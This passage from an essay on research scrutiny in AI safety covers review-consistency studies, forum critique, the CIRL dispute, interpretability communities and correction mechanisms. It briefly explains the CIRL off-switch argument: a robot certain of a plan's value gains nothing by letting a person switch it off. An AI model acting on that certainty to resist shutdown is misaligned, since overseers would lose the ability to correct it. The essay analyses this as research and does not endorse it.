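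More recent evidence comes from ICLR, which publishes its review scores. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to separate paper quality from noise in reviewers' scores, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over those years, even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

This method probably makes reviewers look too consistent. NeurIPS authors withdrew 118 of the 882 duplicated papers after seeing their reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 of the remaining 764, or 26.6%, while Huang's method gives a disagreement rate of 21.9% for comparable papers with four reviewers each. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores come from after the reviewers' discussion, when their views have moved closer together, which the model counts as agreement about quality.

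### How could someone test forum review?

No one appears to have run either kind of study on a forum. One could adapt a method for testing AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 180 errors in machine learning papers and counted how many each system reported. The two best systems found 76.7% and 81.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine learning papers found less than 3%. These figures measure only recall, and a useful reviewer would also have to raise few false alarms.

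Forum writers could agree to plant one error each in a set of posts, and the organizers could reveal the errors after two weeks. Readers would need to know about the trial, which might make them more careful than usual. A simpler study could collect posts that their authors have corrected and count how often a commenter prompted the correction, but it would miss errors nobody noticed.

How well a post's argument is checked probably depends on how many people read it. If an argument has a wrong step and each of three assigned reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If casual readers each have only a 5% chance, 20 of them would do almost as well (1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%), but four would have only about a 19% chance.

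This assumes that people miss errors independently. If everyone on a forum accepts the same mistaken premise, more readers won't help. In a LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment posts, Shah said that reviewers would need better judgment than the authors, and another user replied that they only needed to make different mistakes. Shah agreed but still expected little, because forum comments seldom deal with details and typical commenters know too little machine learning to judge the details of papers.

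### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued heatedly on Twitter about whether forum readers test the right claim. Their dispute was about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two others introduced in 2016.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a person and a robot. Both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behavior. Such a robot can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0. If it lets the person stop the plan when it is bad, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5. But a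 robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by leaving the choice to the person. Critics from the LessWrong community emphasized this limit.

Hadfield-Menell complained that critics were attacking a claim he had never made. He saw CIRL as a language for analyzing possible solutions to alignment, not as a solution, but he said people sought him out for years to persuade him that it did not solve alignment. His strongest point is that critics should test what a paper claims. A theory of the form "if X, then Y" can be useful even when X is unrealistic, and denying X does not refute it.

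Habryka's strongest point is that people learn about an idea from more than one paper. He argued that Russell, the better-known author, had promoted CIRL in much bolder terms, and that critics were reasonably responding to that. He also rejected the charge that LessWrong had dismissed the idea, since the site had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and he had spent more than 50 hours on it himself. He couldn't find anywhere on the site where Hadfield-Menell had explained his own view.

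Lawrence Chan, a coauthor of the grokking paper who had worked at the same Berkeley research center as Hadfield-Menell, partly agreed with both. He guessed that the typical commenter had not read the CIRL paper. Chan recalled hearing Hadfield-Menell explain his view in person several times, but had never written it up. Shah had made the same point in a series of LessWrong posts, so a careful reader could have found it. Chan added that academic reviewers were also bad at telling a framework from an algorithm, and had harshly criticized at least one later paper because they confused the two.

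The number of posts about CIRL is good evidence that the forum paid attention to the paper, but weak evidence that it tested the paper's claims. The exchange can't show how common such misunderstandings are. Hadfield-Menell expected at least four in five trained researchers to have a similar experience on LessWrong, but this was only his impression. He also said that the forum's behavior affects how much he cites it. Some citations may therefore be missing because people who know the forum well don't trust it.

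### Two groups with separate literatures

Objections can also fail to reach a post because the people who know them read something else. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study the insides of language models. The older group works in academic natural language processing and has published such analyses since at least 2016. The newer group turned to language models in 2021 and calls its work mechanistic interpretability, a term Chris Olah coined while studying image networks.

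Until mid-2023, the newer group shared most of its findings on forums, blogs and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help people build dangerous systems. Many academics did not know this literature existed.

When the newer group began publishing at conferences, academics complained that it was reinventing their methods and ignoring their results, some of which were warnings. For example, academics had found that a badly designed probe, a small classifier meant to read information out of a network, could seem to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the criticisms that researchers had already made of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders. Someone who read only the forums could easily have missed these criticisms.

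Posts can also credit the wrong work. Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field attributed it to a paper from that year, but two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Readers who followed the guide would not have found the earlier work.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the newer group's reply that its detailed accounts of how a model computes something gave deeper insight than the older methods. It also argues that the clash was productive because it led both groups to reconsider and combine their techniques. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the newer group for the field's popularity. They write from the academic side, and much of their evidence for the complaints is tweets. The tweets show that several established researchers were frustrated,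 but not how much forum research repeated old work.

### Is the whole field too close-knit?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) make the broader criticism that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and threats to humanity's survival have formed a single "epistemic community," with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions help sustain it. If this criticism is right, members of the community could write a post, comment on it, fund the follow-up and judge a prize for it without anyone questioning an assumption they all share.

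They studied one community and chose not to examine others in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more insular than other research fields or makes more mistakes. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few replies were about how hard the text was to read, and none addressed the criticism. One short thread about an excerpt is weak evidence of how the forum handles criticism.

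Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with fast, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. But the article also warns that ideas are not getting enough outside scrutiny. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, a common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also finances much of the field.

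Writing a paper doesn't guarantee outside checking either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system behind its central claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the coding himself and is promoting rules that would require these checks. The test is also hard to pass because a paper usually appears before anyone has had time to repeat its work, so searching for later replications would be fairer.

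### How missing citations weaken checking

Readers who follow a citation to a post can also see the objections under it. The mirror rule of the invented blogger Ruth Okell gives a model credit only if it picks the same answer after the options are reversed. Suppose a commenter points out that an option such as "both A and B" changes its meaning when the order changes. If 80 of a test's 1,000 questions have such options, a model that knows every answer might score only 92%. If a university team then adopts the rule without citing the post, readers of its paper have no link to the comment, and the conference's reviewers would have to notice the problem themselves.

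This case is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have documented a real one. A real one would be hard to find, because someone would have to prove both that the team used the post and that the objection in its comments was correct. The sparse autoencoder work shows that a paper can also avoid a problem raised in the comments on an earlier post. A commenter had asked about an odd choice of penalty in the Conjecture post, and the later paper did not repeat that choice. But one of the paper's authors had noticed the problem himself, so the comment may have made no difference.

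Missing citations can also make an untested claim look well supported. Suppose paper A takes a claim from a post without citing it, paper B cites A for the claim, and paper C cites both. C appears to have two independent sources, but both papers' support for the claim comes from the same post, and no one has tested the claim.

The closest documented chain began with a paper. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the best one. The formula measures how far this selection shifts the model's answers from their usual distribution, using a quantity called KL divergence:

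KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Several later studies relied on this formula, but as Schaeffer and colleagues recount, it is only an upper bound. For example, suppose that a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, that the scorer rates the first higher, and that n is 4. The output is the first answer unless all four attempts produce the second, so the first answer's probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16. The true divergence is (15/16) ln(15/8) + (1/16) ln(1/8), or about 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64.

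The error is small when a model can give a huge number of answers, each unlikely, as with long texts, so the later results might barely change. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked. Because the later studies had cited their source, anyone who learned of the error could find which ones to recheck. If the formula had come from an uncited post, a correction there would have reached few of the people who needed it.

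### When posts correct papers

Informal writing also exposes errors that reviewers missed. In 2023, the conference ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award for a method of training models without choosing a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Francesco Orabona, an expert on such methods, argued in a blog post that the core contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees already existed.

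A year earlier, Nicholas Carlini and others had challenged the claim in another ICML award-winning paper that a method of condensing training data protects privacy. They reported in a preprint that the method did no better than a naive baseline, and that one of the paper's proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

People who read only the original paper may never see such objections. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, "Doc2Vec," a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has publicly said that his coauthor's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

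Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers could submit challenges to other people's papers or their own, and a criticized paper's authors would take part in the review. They chose a broader name than "reproducibility" because people can draw misleading conclusions from a reproducible result. They doubt that stricter review before publication would be enough, since reviewers have only a few weeks and a deep flaw can take much longer to find and demonstrate.

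A critique published in such a conference track would have passed review, and later authors could cite it like any other paper. On a blog, a critique's reception can depend on how many followers the blogger has, and the criticized authors can dismiss it because nobody has reviewed it.

But the track would need expert reviewers, whom Schaeffer and colleagues describe as scarce. Reviewers would also have to stop well-known authors from using their role in the process to block fair criticism. Several members of Schaeffer's group, including Orabona, have written critiques of the kind the track would publish, so they have an interest in the idea as well as experience.

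ICLR allows public comments on submissions, with mixed results. Rylan Schaeffer used one to argue that a paper had suppressed evidence against its claims. By his group's account, the area chair rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the rejection and chose the paper for a spotlight.

The proposed track would cover conference papers, so it would not help someone who finds a mistake in a post. The planned Alignment Journal could review some of the arguments made in posts once their authors write them up. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel say they plan to pay reviewers and publish their names. Each accepted paper would come with a short guide in which the reviewers explain its main contribution, intended readers and caveats. Readers would be less likely to miss those caveats than an objection far down a comment thread. The journal would not publish replications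 of experiments at first, so researchers who repeat someone's experiment would still need to report the result elsewhere.
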